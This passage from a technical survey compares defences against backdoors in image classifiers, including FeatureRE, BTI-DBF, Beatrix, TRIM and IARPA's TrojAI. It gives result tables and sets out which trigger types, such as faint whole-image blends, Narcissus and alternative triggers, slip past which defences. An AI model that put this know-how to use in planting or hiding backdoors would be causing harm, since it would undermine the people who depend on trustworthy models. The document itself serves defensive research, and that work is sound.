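| Image filter | 83% | 60% | 50% | 93% |
| Warp | 78% | 73% | 73% | 93% |
| Input-aware pattern | 58% | 55% | 55% | 95% |

The older methods detected the patch trigger well but the other triggers poorly. K-Arm found none of the 20 filter backdoors. In smaller tests, FeatureRE found eight of ten clean-label backdoors and four of five backdoors that used ISSBA's sample-specific noise.

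FeatureRE needs only about ten clean pictures per class. Once FeatureRE has found the trigger's features, the defender can reverse their sign. This lowered the average attack success rate for the filter, warp and input-aware triggers from 96.8% to 0.3%. Attackers who control training and know about such a defence can make trigger features less distinct from ordinary ones, which reduced FeatureRE's accuracy to 65% in one test.

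BTI-DBF, a later method, starts from the clean features. It looks for a mask m that solves

min over m of L(B(ma), y) − L(B((1 − m)a), y)

where y is the picture's correct label. The first term favours features that are enough to classify clean pictures correctly, and the second favours leaving nothing useful outside the mask. The remaining features should then belong to the backdoor. In a second step, a generator looks for a change to the picture that affects those remaining features as much as possible and the clean ones as little as possible.

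*BAN* (2024) points out that nothing in the first step limits the size of the mask, so the search can select every feature and leave none for the backdoor. Constraining the mask fixed this problem in the paper's tests.

Whether BTI-DBF can recover a trigger still depends on the trigger's type. In one *REFINE* (2025) example, it recovered a *BadNets* patch well, but for a blended picture it produced a pattern quite unlike the real one. A defender who cleans inputs with the wrong pattern may damage the inputs' ordinary features and leave the trigger in place. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar failure with a faint checkerboard over the whole picture. The network's predictions for BTI-DBF's generated pictures were spread almost evenly across the classes, so the recovered pattern did not activate the backdoor. The paper suggests that BTI-DBF works by separating the trigger from the picture's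 content in space, which is impossible when the two overlap everywhere. A defence that searches features may therefore still assume that the trigger occupies its own part of the picture.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* presents a detector that examines combinations of features using Gram matrices, which are tables of the products of every pair of features. Suppose that ships score 8 for water and 0 for wheels, while trucks score 0 for water and 8 for wheels. The product of the two scores is 0 for both classes. A triggered picture that scores 8 on both has a product of 64, although neither score is unusual by itself. The method therefore suits triggers made from familiar features, such as the aeroplane-and-car composite that Beatrix detected. It also implies that the detector can miss a trigger that produces the same combinations as clean members of the target class.

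### What comparative tests cover

Most of these results come from the designers of the defences, who choose the attacks they test. *BackdoorBench* (*International Journal of Computer Vision*, 2025) provides common code, data and measures for comparing defences, although half of its attacks use the same trigger in every sample. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview by some of the same researchers, concludes that a defence at one stage is not enough against attacks that span several stages, and recommends combining checks on the data, the model and the inputs.

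Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defences relied on tests with MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence. Only nine papers measured how well the triggers were hidden. *BadNets* patches and blended images were the most common test triggers, and the five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

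The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using five attacks (*BadNets*, blending, WaNet, AdvDoor and *Narcissus*), four network architectures and about 15 defences. The choice between a patch, a blend and a warp made little difference on MNIST but a large one on CIFAR-100. Two defences, PDB and NAD, reduced the ASR of the simpler triggers to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. PDB acts during training, while NAD retrains a finished network to imitate a clean one.

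On CIFAR-100, *Narcissus* was much harder to stop. Two defences, one of them Metasift, suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, Metasift did best. It selects trustworthy data before training, and it held the ASR of patches, blends and warps to 0.7% or less with a clean accuracy of about 71%. NAD ruined clean accuracy on ImageNet, and PDB did not finish in a reasonable time.

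In a separate test, Neural Cleanse, BAN and UNICORN detected networks with successful *BadNets* and AdvDoor backdoors across architectures, but missed those with successful *Narcissus* backdoors. *UNICORN* (2023) aims to handle different kinds of trigger with one inversion method, but still assumes that a triggered picture looks similar to the original.

The AdvDoor result qualifies the argument about whole-image triggers, because AdvDoor's universal perturbation also covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse only needs to find a small patch that exploits the same weakness, not the full perturbation, and such a patch presumably exists for AdvDoor.

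The five attacks leave large gaps because none uses real objects or patterns computed from the individual picture. All their triggers are digital, and all are static if WaNet counts as one fixed warp. The reviewers also ran every defence with its default settings, which they admit probably underestimates some of them. In ten repeated runs of one *BadNets* attack, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single published figure may depend heavily on chance.

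TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested competing teams' detectors on data that the organisers kept hidden. It began in 2020 and covered images, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running inputs through it. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare. Trigger inversion takes much more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

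These conclusions are about methods and model sizes, not particular kinds of trigger. Reese and colleagues also found that a detector for one domain often fails in another, and that training without an attacker can produce exploitable "natural Trojans". They call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. In their executive summary, they call traditional detection obsolete for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. This fairly describes the difficulty with topics and conditions, but it is too sweeping for fixed strings, which the scanners described earlier can often recover.

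Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested a wider range of triggers in September 2026. Their region-by-region repair method, TRIM, needs only the network's outputs, not its weights or clean data. The table compares its results with the best result from three other defences that work on inputs.

| Trigger | ASR without a defence | Best ASR among the other three | ASR with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 97.2% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
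| Blended | 100% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Two patches | 91.6% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| Pieces spread over the picture | 88.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Input-aware pattern | 98.1% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| VSSC object | 91.6% | 35.6% | 5.1% |

The VSSC test used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the other tests used CIFAR-10. The input-aware pattern was the hardest trigger for TRIM because, according to Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, such patterns are difficult to isolate in one region and seldom match the triggers TRIM has stored from earlier pictures.

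The paper describes the triggers in that comparison as 3 × 3 pixels, so the blended trigger was apparently a faint patch and not a picture blended over the whole image. The result may therefore not hold for whole-image triggers. TRIM ignores regions larger than a quarter of the picture, and the main tests do not include a warp. The "physical" triggers were simulated patches, not photographed objects. One attack in the ImageNet tests, called "dynamic", had an ASR of 10.5% before any defence, about what guessing would give with ten classes, so the reduction to 5.9% is not evidence of protection. TRIM also lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 85.8%, and its more careful version takes about seven seconds per ImageNet picture.

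### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

A defender who has recovered a trigger may still fail to remove the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues saw this in 2019 with a face-recognition network whose trigger was a square covering 7% of the picture. Neural Cleanse recovered a different pattern, less than a tenth of the size and in another place. When they switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered pattern, that pattern's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the original square still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network instead, on correctly labelled pictures that carried the recovered pattern, lowered the original square's ASR to 3.7%.

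Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for alternative triggers, which have different pixels from the training trigger but lead to the same region of the network's features. They first averaged the features of clean pictures, μ_clean, and of the same pictures with the trigger, μ_trig. The direction from one average to the other is

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

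In a network with a *BadNets* backdoor, moving clean pictures' features 60% of the way along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%. The researchers then computed a faint change for each picture that raised the target class's score and moved its features along d.

They did this again after repairing backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with NAD or with BAN, which retrains a network while disturbing its neurons. Random guessing would give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 10%.

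| Training trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-aware pattern | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

After the repairs, the original triggers worked little better than chance in most cases, so the repairs had almost completely succeeded by the usual measure. However, alternative triggers still worked most of the time. Retraining on these triggers with correct labels did not solve the problem, because the researchers could usually compute new ones.

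Part of this success may come from an ordinary weakness in the network rather than from the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues computed each alternative trigger for a single picture, like an adversarial example, so it might also fool a clean network. Before any repair, an ordinary adversarial attack that did not use the direction d reached the target class for 98% of pictures on the network with the patch backdoor. The researchers checked that the original triggers had no effect on clean networks, but report no such check for the alternatives.

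The trigger families in *Lilith* are stronger evidence that different patterns can share a backdoor, because variations outside the chosen limits failed. In either case, a low attack success rate for the known trigger does not prove that a repaired network is safe. Abad, Franch and colleagues point out that sharing a backdoor also helps with detection, because any pattern that activates the backdoor can expose it.

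### Assumptions on each axis

"No direct assumption" in the table means that the method's design does not depend on that property, whether or not anyone has shown that the method works on every such trigger.

| Defence | Visibility | Meaning | Design | Form | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Needs a small patch to activate the backdoor, so faint whole-image triggers can escape | Large objects can escape, and honest features can cause false alarms | No direct assumption, but *Narcissus* escaped | Suits objects that appear in the same place | Needs one pattern that works on most pictures |
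| STRIP | Faint triggers may not survive mixing | Objects that overlap the main subject can escape | No direct assumption | Triggers near the centre can escape | The trigger must still work when the rest of the picture changes |
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | No direct assumption | Honest subgroups can look like poison | Triggers that imitate the target class may not stand apart | No direct assumption | Pixels may vary if the features are similar |
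| FeatureRE | The whole picture may change, but only slightly | Large objects may exceed the limit on change | No direct assumption | Large objects may exceed the limit on change | Pixels may vary, but the trigger's features must stay nearly constant |
| BTI-DBF | Recovered a patch, but not a blend or a faint checkerboard | No direct assumption | No direct assumption | No direct assumption | Needs trigger features that are separate from the clean ones |
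| Beatrix | No direct assumption | Found a composite of two ordinary objects | Triggers that imitate the target class may escape | No direct assumption | Pixels may vary if the combinations of features are unusual |
| TRIM | Needs a trigger in regions smaller than a quarter of the picture | Worked on inserted objects | No direct assumption | Tested on simulated patches, not photographed objects | Position may vary, but input-aware patterns were the hardest |
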